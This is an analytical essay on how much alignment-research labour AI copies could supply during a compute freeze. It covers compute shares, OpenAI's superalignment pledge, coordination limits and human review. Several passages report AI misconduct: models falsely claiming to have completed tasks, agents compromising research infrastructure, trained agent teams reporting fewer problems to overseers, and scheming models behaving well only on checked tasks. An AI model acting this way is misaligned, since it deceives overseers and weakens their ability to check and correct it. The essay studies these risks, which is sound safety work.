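Clymer's computation figure has the largest effect, but analysts no longer need it now that they can count tokens. Of the remaining factual questions, model size matters most. It is also the hardest to settle in advance, because nobody knows how large the first near-automation model will be.

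If the model has 10 trillion parameters and needs 1 million tokens for an hour of research, the same 480,000 H100-equivalents would do about 91,000 researcher-years of work a year. That is 150 times the low baseline for the human field and 30 times the high one. Long contexts could reduce that output several times over, but it would still exceed the present field's working time if all the chips did alignment research.

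The date also matters, because if computing capacity doubles every seven months, an estimate made a year later starts with about 3.3 times as many chips. Fourteen months after October 2025, Epoch AI's method would give about 41 million researcher-years for OpenAI, assuming the company's capacity grew as fast as the world's and nothing else changed.

### Differences in what the estimates count

Finnveden's copies all do alignment research, while Dean's copies do AI research in general and GPT-5 mostly answered customers' requests. Dividing the last two by the number of alignment researchers compares a whole AI workforce with a small part of the human one, which makes the ratios large. Clymer put the number of AI researchers and engineers worldwide at 200,000. Epoch AI's 10 million researcher-years are about 50 times that number, but 17,000 times the low baseline for alignment. If the developer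 gave alignment 1% of the chips, the ratio to the low baseline would fall to 170.

The estimates also cover different shares of the world's computing power. Finnveden's 500,000 H100-equivalents were a quarter of what he thought the world had in early 2023, but only about 2.5% of the total at the end of 2025. Dean and Epoch AI each describe a single company and count only some of its chips. Dean counts the 6% that run AI researchers, while Epoch AI counts the 44% that run models for users. If Dean's company ran copies on all its chips, it would have about 17 times as many copies, or 440 million researcher-years a year, but no computing power left for training, experiments or customers.

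Counting copies can mislead even when two estimates describe the same chips. If Dean's company ran each copy at 45 tokens a second instead of 230, it would have almost six times as many copies but produce only about 15% more output.

A developer that began a freeze could settle most of these questions from its own records. It would know how many chips it had, how large the model was and how many tokens the chips produced at each speed and context length. It would still have to measure how many tokens an hour of alignment research takes, and could start by giving the model projects its own researchers had already finished.

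## How much computing power alignment work would receive in a freeze

In Dean's forecast, alignment research uses about 1.4% of the leading company's computing power in early 2027. If the company froze its best model, it could raise this share to 77% without taking chips from customers, which would multiply the number of copies working on alignment by 55. OpenAI's record suggests that alignment research would get much less than 77% unless someone enforced that share.

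### What stopping training would release

Dean divides the company's computing power among six uses. Alignment isn't listed separately, but it receives 3% to 5% of the computing power for internal work, which covers synthetic data (text that existing models write for training new ones), experiments and running AI researchers.

| Use | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
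| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Alignment (already counted above) | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The whole table is a best guess, and Dean doesn't explain the alignment share. According to a footnote that seems to refer to it, the share "spikes" in AI 2027's other ending, in which the company slows down.

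In early 2027, training runs and synthetic data together take 57% of computing power, and experiments and AI researchers take another 20%, for a total of 77%. A freeze would end the training runs, remove most of the need for synthetic data, and leave little purpose for capabilities research, which uses nearly all of the 20%.

OpenAI and Anthropic used more of their computing power for customers in 2025 than the 30% Dean assumed. OpenAI's share was about half. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, or 60% and 40%. A freeze that left customers' computing power alone could therefore have released at most 50% to 60% of the total at these two companies. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 79% and 95% of their compute budgets on research and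 training in the parts of 2025 that their filings cover.

Training runs may also use less computing power than the table suggests. Dean gives them ten times as much as experiments in 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing power that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A freeze that stopped only the final runs might free few chips, and the company could keep using the rest to develop the next model's methods.

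### Three ways to divide the chips

Alignment might keep its present share of computing power, receive what training frees up, or receive everything except what customers use. In each case, the alignment researchers would have to divide their chips between running copies of the AI and doing experiments. Dean's company uses 6% of its computing power for running AI researchers and 14% for experiments in early 2027, so 30% of its research chips run copies.

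The next table applies that split to the company's 7 million H100-equivalents, using two rates from the earlier comparison of the estimates. Each H100-equivalent that runs copies supplies about 21 researcher-years a year if the model is GPT-5, and about 0.19 if the model has 10 trillion parameters and needs 1 million tokens for an hour of research.

| What alignment receives | Share of the company's computing power | H100-equivalents | Researcher-years per year, large model | Researcher-years per year, GPT-5 |
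|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its present share | 1.4% | 99,000 | 5,600 | 620,000 |
| Also the training runs | 31% | 2.2 million | 125,000 | 14 million |
| Also the synthetic data | 58% | 4 million | 230,000 | 25 million |
| Everything except customer service and monitoring | 77% | 5.4 million | 310,000 | 34 million |

The large-model column is the safer guide because a near-automation model may be much bigger than GPT-5. Even in that column, alignment's present share of computing power supplies nine times as much working time as the low baseline of 600 people and almost twice as much as the high baseline of 3,000. The figure in the last row is about 500 times the low baseline and 100 times the high one.

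The choice between the first row and the last has a larger effect than the 33-fold range in published figures for tokens per research-hour. The company controls this choice, but not that range.

In the last case, 3% of the computing power goes to monitoring, which should be enough. Dean assumes that half of what the other models read and write is checked by a model that needs a tenth as much computing power, so monitoring takes a twentieth of the computing power used by the models being monitored. Monitoring both customer use and the alignment copies would then take 2.2% of the total.

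If customers used half of the computing power, as they did at OpenAI in 2025, the share in the last case would fall from 77% to 47%, and the large-model count from 310,000 to about 190,000.

### The 20% that OpenAI promised

OpenAI publicly promised a share of its computing power to a plan much like the freeze proposal. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Over the next four years, the effort was to receive 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

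Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI budgeted the team's computing power quarterly and routinely refused requests for extra chips mid-quarter. The company disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

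In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This is close to the 1.25% that Dean's table implies for alignment in 2024.

Kahn's sources mostly agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about when it began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The sources said that with Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its allocation.

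The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% at first and most of the total in the last year.

It was also unclear who should receive the computing power. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it was keeping its promise to give 20% to safety-related research over several years. NDTV quoted a post by Altman that described the commitment as covering safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to the new effort. But OpenAI described the effort as additional to its existing safety work on models such as ChatGPT. If work on current products counts, a company could reach 20% without giving its alignment researchers any more computing power.

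Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the computing power it promised would have become a smaller share of its total each year, because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The promised 20% of that is about 21,000, which was 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.2% by the end of 2025. These percentages are rough, since "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A promise for a freeze would keep up with growth better if it were a share of current capacity, with an agreed way to calculate it and someone outside the company to check.

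### Where the chips went in August 2026

A company that cannot use its chips for one kind of work will quickly use them for another. OpenAI had a small test of this in summer 2026, when it restricted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with tighter controls and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 7, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required staff to run Astra only in more secure environments.

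In the week that followed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed before the decline, and that the total fell by about 2%.

OpenAI thinks its staff were switching some training and experiments to other models, which fits what researchers told it. The company concludes that computing power affected by new controls will naturally move to other research uses. The week is good evidence that chips will not sit idle, and it suggests that a freeze on only one class of models would mostly redirect capabilities work to other classes.

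The switch is poor evidence about how much computing power alignment would gain in a freeze. OpenAI did not report how much of the redirected computing power, if any, went to alignment research. The switch was also easy because researchers could keep doing similar work on another model. A full freeze would rule out much of that work, so the company would have to choose between using the chips for alignment, using them to serve customers and renting them to someone else. The figures also cover only one week of one kind of training, and the starting point was unusual because most of the Astra-class computing power had gone to testing the new safety and security measures during the previous two and a half weeks.

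### How the count grows during a freeze

The count could grow as the company added chips and made the same capability cheaper to run. If alignment's share stays the same, the growth formula is:

count after t years = starting count × (chip growth × efficiency gain)ᵗ

Chip growth is the factor by which the company's computing power increases each year. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the computation needed for the same work falls.

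OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. It planned to spend about three times its 2025 compute budget in 2026, so threefold annual growth is a reasonable figure for a company that keeps expanding. If a company rents its chips and holds its budget constant, its computing power would grow only as fast as computing power became cheaper. In 2025, Dean forecast that a dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

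The efficiency gain is harder to estimate. Alexander's 2026 figure of 200% a year for training efficiency means that training an AI to a given level of capability takes a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. Finnveden's square-root rule implies that the computation needed to run it would then fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the square root of 3.

The next table shows the result after two years, starting from the 5,600 researcher-years that alignment's present share would supply with a large model.

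| Chip growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Growth over two years | Researcher-years per year, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 5,600 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 2-fold | 11,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3-fold | 17,000 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 6-fold | 33,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 9-fold | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 27-fold | 151,000 |

At the highest growth rates, alignment would have more labour after two years at its present share of computing power than it would get on the first day by taking over all the training runs. But about 84% of the two years' work would be done in the second year, and a six-month freeze would end with only 2.3 times as many copies as it began with. In a freeze as short as the leads Finnveden considered, how the existing chips are divided matters much more than growth.

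The efficiency gain would be smaller if the freeze ruled out training a smaller model of equal ability. If the freeze allowed it, someone would still have to do the research, and methods that get the same ability from a smaller model often get more ability from a large one. Clear cases of equal ability at a lower cost may also be rare. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, is cheaper to run than Claude Fable 5, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, but it is also better at many tasks, so a strict freeze might forbid it.

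Chip growth could slow if every leading developer froze at once. Dean forecasts that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's total growing 2.25-fold and the company's share growing 1.5-fold. The leading companies cannot all take a larger share from one another, but they could still take it from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably had less than half.

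### The customers who pay for the chips

Growth at these rates requires money, and most plans for a freeze would put some of that money at risk. The Stack reported that when the launch of GPT-5 left OpenAI short of computing power in August 2025, Altman put paying ChatGPT users first and existing commitments to business customers second. After Google's Gemini did better on benchmarks later that year, he declared a "code red" and moved internal resources to ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). A company that froze alone would face the same pressure continually, because its rivals would keep releasing better models.

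Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's revenue in July 2026 was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. If Anthropic still used 40% of its computing power to serve customers, moving each percentage point of its total capacity from customers to alignment would cost it about $1.6 billion a year in revenue.

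That revenue pays for the chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra. It could have lost about 40% of its revenue and still covered that spending, with nothing left for staff or anything else.

Long contracts make a fall in revenue more dangerous. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic must honour its cloud contracts even though its customers can leave at any time. An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's cash at $131 billion. That would cover a little over three years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but only a sixth of the commitments. The same contracts would keep new chips arriving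 during a freeze, whether or not Anthropic could afford them.

Customers may not leave quickly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models did poorly against its rivals' in the third quarter, yet its revenue grew 45% in three months. A freeze of a few months might therefore slow a company's growth without reducing its revenue, but a two-year freeze would be much riskier.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would slow the development of the most advanced AI only as part of an industry-wide effort, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. In a joint freeze, no participant would lose customers to another participant's better model, so the companies could keep much of the revenue that pays for the alignment copies. They would still have to worry about developers outside the agreement, including the makers of open-weight models.

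## Why the copies' output falls short of their number

If the company in Dean's forecast gave alignment 77% of its computing power, its AI copies could supply about 500 times the working time of 600 researchers, even if the model were large and expensive. But alignment research would speed up by less than that, because the copies would repeat one another's work, wait for one another's results, and compete for chips to run experiments. They would also be poorly suited to some research, and people could check only part of what they produced.

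### Duplicated work and work that has to wait

Economists usually describe the returns to extra researchers with a power law:

pace of progress = constant × (amount of research labour)^λ

The power, λ (lambda), is at most 1. If it equals 1, twice as much labour produces progress twice as fast. A lower value allows for researchers who duplicate work or get in each other's way. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a version that applies the power to labour and compute together. Forecasters of AI progress have used both 0.4 and 0.7, which give very different results for a large workforce.

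| Increase in labour | Increase in progress, λ = 0.4 | Increase in progress, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 100 times | 6 times | 25 times |
| 500 times | 12 times | 77 times |
| 1,000 times | 16 times | 126 times |
| 10,000 times | 40 times | 631 times |

At a power of 0.4, each doubling of the pace takes almost six times as much labour, and 1,000 average researchers achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times faster. That seems too pessimistic for a field with many separate problems.

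The power applies to additional workers and not to faster ones, so speed matters a great deal. Finnveden's corrected estimate has 46,000 researchers who each do 15 months of work a month, or 1,150 times the working time of 600 people. There are 77 times as many workers, which a power of 0.4 turns into a factor of 5.7. Their speed multiplies this by 15, giving 85 times the progress, provided that they don't spend their time waiting for experiments. If the same increase in working time came entirely from extra workers, it would give 17 times the progress.

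Under the power law, enough extra researchers can produce any pace of progress. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because an algorithm only needs to be discovered once. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

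Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore takes useful research effort to be the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(effort available, effort that existing tools can coordinate)

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many engineers join the project, they cannot double productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. Better tools might be a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once, or software that manages a team of agents.

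In a freeze, this would limit how many copies are useful. If existing tools could coordinate only 50,000 copies, another 250,000 would add nothing until the developer found better ways to organise them. A freeze could allow such improvements, since they need no new model. Trammell doesn't estimate the limit and thinks researchers have barely studied it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, claims more specifically that alignment researchers do not "stack". In his view, four times as many highly skilled people would not finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each pursues a different intuition. He thinks assistants could perhaps double the speed of one leading researcher, but a second leading researcher usually starts a separate line of work.

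In Soares's simplified example, every line of work would succeed after 30 years, so a hundred researchers would take as long as one. Soares accepts that real lines of work differ in length and that extra people therefore help a little. If the lengths were spread evenly between 10 and 50 years, then on average one researcher would take 30 years, the quickest of nine would take 14, and the quickest of 99 would take 10.4. Going from nine researchers to 99 would therefore save less than four years.

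Fast copies could do much better than this. One of Finnveden's groups would do 30 years of sequential work in two years if it could follow a line of research alone. To do that, it would need the judgement that sets leading researchers apart, which a near-automation model may lack. If so, the copies might instead assist the few people who have it. Soares arrived at his twofold gain by thinking about human assistants, and thousands of tireless copies might achieve more.

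Soares's evidence is mostly personal observation, including several failed attempts to get research leaders to work in the same direction. Copies should be easier to organise, since a developer can assign a thousand of them to one line of research. Trammell points out that new copies can start with identical weights and context. They can also share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

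Sharing everything does not by itself prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared their attempts and notes while working on libexpat, a program that reads XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the duplicates added nothing to the best score. They duplicated the first feature before either could see the other's attempt. They duplicated the second even though one agent had posted a note claiming the work, because the other would have had to reread that note to notice.

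Assigning different jobs to the agents helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles cut the running time of programs for graphics chips by 1.9% to 27.5% compared with agents that worked independently. Anthropic's April experiment found that identical copies also tend to have the same ideas, which Trammell calls a severe limitation of current models.

How much parallel copies help also depends on the task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents beat a single agent on three of four tasks, in one case by 21%. They did no better than the single agent on the fourth task, improving the training of a small chatbot, which was the most like AI research.

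To measure the returns, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, giving teams of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch. Across five programs, the average share of automated tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 21% with eight and 29% with 128.

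Time taken is easier to compare with the power law. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, eight agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, while 128 agents did so at the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, so speed grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.4. This estimate is rough because it comes from one program and the checks were half an hour apart.

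A smaller test gives a similar result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, with one of them as chief executive. For the same total number of tokens, the organisation reached about the same average score as a single agent in a third of the calculated time. A threefold speedup from nine agents implies that speed grows with the number of agents to the power of 0.5. The organisation helped most on knowledge work that the agents could divide up and didn't help on coding benchmarks.

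These tasks took hours, and longer research projects could offer more separate things to do. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Willison calculates that the effort's 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At Epoch AI's median of 340,000 tokens per research-hour, they amount to about 440 researcher-years, and the whole project took less than a week. A very large team can evidently be useful on one problem, but without a smaller team for comparison, we can't tell how much the last 9,000 agents added.

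### Chips for experiments

Waiting for experiments may reduce the copies' output even more than duplicated work does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company, each with that employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour. Computing power for training and experiments would keep growing only at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

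The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone and how long the copies would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Time needed for ordinary progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 to 5, 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
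| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years, 10 in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. With 900 times the labour, that corresponds to raising 900 to a power of 0.1 to 0.44. Most of the researchers thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. Their estimates should already include some loss from duplicated work, since one of them warned that extra workers might mostly create code for each other to review. Applying the power law as well would count part of that loss twice.

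The researchers disagreed mainly about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. One expected experiments to go 5% faster if none ever had a bug, while two others expected them to go two to five times faster. Estimates of the benefit from running experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times, while another thought it hardly mattered. The sample was very small, with only five people from the interviewers' professional networks, and they were very unsure of their answers.

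The formula in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* shows how such different answers can arise. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Kwa also used, but here it measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Suppose that the two count equally at the start, computing power stays fixed and labour grows 900-fold. Before any penalty for duplicated work:

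- With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can never more than double.
- With an elasticity of 1, it grows 30-fold.
- With an elasticity of 2, it grows 240-fold.

The researchers' range falls almost entirely between the first two results. If the elasticity is below 1, adding copies speeds up progress only up to a limit, beyond which more copies don't help unless they also have more chips for their experiments.

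Chips would be scarcer in a freeze than in Forethought's scenario because the copies and their experiments would have to share them. If each agent needs its own chips for experiments, the number of agents is:

agents = alignment's chips ÷ (chips to run one agent + chips for its experiments)

In Dean's forecast, alignment's present share of computing power comes to 99,000 H100-equivalents. Running one agent nonstop at human speed takes about 0.2 of a chip with GPT-5 and about 23 chips with the 10-trillion-parameter model that needs 1 million tokens per research-hour.

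| Chips for each agent's experiments | Example | Agents, GPT-5 | Agents, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Anthropic's August study | 183,000 | 4,200 |
| 8 | Anthropic's week-long runs on larger models | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | Invented figure for research on training large models | 99 | 97 |

If the model needs few chips to run, experiments quickly become the main limit. Raising the chips each agent uses for experiments from a third of a chip to eight cuts the number of agents by a factor of 15. With the large model, the same change removes only about a quarter of the agents because each one already takes so many chips to run. At 1,000 experiment chips per agent, there would be fewer agents than human researchers, whichever model the company uses. Raising alignment's share to 77% would multiply every count in the table by 55, and agents could also share experiments instead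 of each running their own.

Alignment research may be less limited by chips than capabilities research is. Carlsmith thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power. Many examine an existing model's behaviour or internals, so they don't require training a new one. Others are small, like those in Anthropic's August study. The researchers in the Forethought interviews expected small experiments to gain most from AI labour, because writing the code takes most of the time. If alignment work consists mainly of small experiments, Forethought's range of 2 to 20 may be too low for it.

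This advantage could disappear. Carlsmith warns that if pre-training produces models that scheme (pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later), researchers might have to test many ways of pre-training. This is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Results from small models may also fail to carry over to larger ones. One interviewed researcher thought that training on human ratings might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic's April method similarly failed to measurably improve a commercial model.

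A freeze also limits testing, because researchers can try methods on the frozen model and on weaker ones, but not on the stronger model they eventually hope to align. They must judge how well the results will carry over to that model, however many chips they have.

### Research without a clear test of success

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus mainly on judgements of this kind in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a new model is safe, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage the work.

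Their argument starts from what an automated research programme has to deliver. Before using a more capable model, the developer needs an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming. Some of the work behind that estimate, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria. Other tasks are "fuzzy", meaning experts can reasonably disagree about whether the result is good. The most dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent way, so asking more people doesn't help.

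One such task is deciding what an indirect test shows about alignment. Developers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, so combining their results as if they were independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on one hidden assumption, they may provide only as much evidence as a single paper, which would leave the probability at 33%.

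Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI researchers may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model being tested recognize the test. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

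In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but in alignment people may discover the error only after the developer has released a dangerous model. A copy whose work contributed to the decision to release it has done harm, which a count of researcher-equivalents cannot represent. If people react by distrusting everything the copies write, they avoid the mistake but lose much of the benefit, because a thousand AI papers might then change their minds no more than ten from trusted colleagues.

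The tasks that stay with people also limit how much the copies can help with everything else. If the mix of tasks stays the same, the limit is:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people must still do)

If 600 people still have to do 30% of the work, they can produce at most as much as 2,000 people do now. If they have to do 10%, the limit is 6,000, and if they have to do 1%, it is 60,000. Once there are enough copies to reach the limit, adding more makes no difference. This may be one reason an hour of an agent's running time at OpenAI in August 2026 was worth much less than an hour of human time.

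Carlsmith is more optimistic, at least about the large part of alignment research that is ordinary empirical science. Researchers can repeat an experiment, change one part of it and see whether a prediction holds. They also have better access to what they study than biologists or neuroscientists do, because they can inspect every part of a model and run tests at the speed of a computer. People have a good record of judging this kind of work even when there is no single score to improve.

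Carlsmith proposes using automated empirical research to find better ways of judging the rest of alignment research. In one experiment, a developer would train an AI without recent results in string theory, and physicists from other fields would use it to try to reach the same results. If they succeeded, the method might also help people judge alignment research that they can't fully evaluate. In another experiment, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help.

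A third approach is to study how AI performance carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can judge physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. The result gives some evidence of how a model trained on the second level would do on the third. This doesn't work if the model is scheming, because it could behave well on the tasks that people can check and badly on the rest.

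Bowkis and colleagues propose some similar experiments, including tasks that only experts can judge. But they are less confident that success on such tasks would carry over to the tasks that matter. Nobody can measure how well a method works on a task if nobody can tell good answers from bad ones. Existing methods for breaking a hard judgement into easier parts also handle shared errors poorly when recombining the parts.

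How much the copies help therefore depends on how much conceptual research a freeze requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching an AI that can safely do all alignment research will mainly take much more empirical work of the current kind, rather than major conceptual advances. A near-automation model would be well suited to that work, and many copies would help a good deal. Carlsmith thinks that going on to build a safe superintelligence would probably take more conceptual work, and the number of copies would then be a poor guide to their progress.

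### How much people can check

People also have to keep up with the work that the copies do well. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, which adds up to about 860 billion tokens in 24 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, or 160,000 tokens, so 600 people can read 96 million tokens a day. The agents write about 9,000 times as much, or 3,000 times as much if they also stop after eight hours.

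Lermen expects the gap to grow about 100-fold in four years if computing power keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it. The gap would also grow during a freeze if the company could still add chips.

The comparison overstates how much people need to read, because most of the tokens are intermediate reasoning and failed attempts. People don't read a human colleague's every thought either. At 340,000 tokens per research-hour, the agents do about 1,270 researcher-years of work a day. If each researcher-year produces one 10,000-word paper, each of the 600 people has about two papers to read a day, which takes less than an hour and a half.

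Checking the papers takes much longer than reading them. If a careful review takes one person a full day, the 600 people could review fewer than half of the papers, and they would have no time for their own research. If a review includes repeating the main experiment and takes a week, they could cover about a tenth.

Reviewers could check a random sample of the papers instead of all of them. If 1% of the papers contain a given flaw, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed paper. If only one paper in a thousand has the flaw, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. These sample sizes don't depend on how many papers the copies write, so sampling works as well for a million copies as for a thousand. Sampling shows how common a flaw is, but it doesn't identify most of the flawed papers. It also misses errors that reviewers can't recognise.

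Summaries could help people follow the research as a whole, but they would have to be several thousand times shorter than the agents' combined output for people to read them, and a mistake or omission could easily go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. The developer would score them by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original work. People could check a few papers thoroughly, and there would be fewer hidden connections between them. However, the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so a paper could score well while repeating their errors.

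Only AI review can grow with the workforce. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, several agents approved a change to a program before another agent found a case in which it failed. The others withdrew their approval, then reviewed the change again after its author fixed the problem. Mathematics allows an even better automated check. OpenAI verified its Navier–Stokes result with the proof checker Lean, so nobody had to read 300 billion tokens to know that the proof was valid.

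Outside mathematics and code, an AI reviewer that is a copy of the researcher may miss the same mistakes. A developer could instead use another company's model, or an older one with different training, but it might be less capable than the agents it reviews. Lermen also points out that the plan is circular, because it needs trustworthy AI reviewers and the research is meant to make AI trustworthy. People tend to check less carefully after a system has been right several times, so they may not notice when the reviewers start to fail.

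Training agents to work well together could also make them less open with the people in charge. In safety tests of the model that Zarov and colleagues trained, agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but in two of the three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers as training went on. The researchers suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test the explanation. They plan to try rewarding reports in future work.
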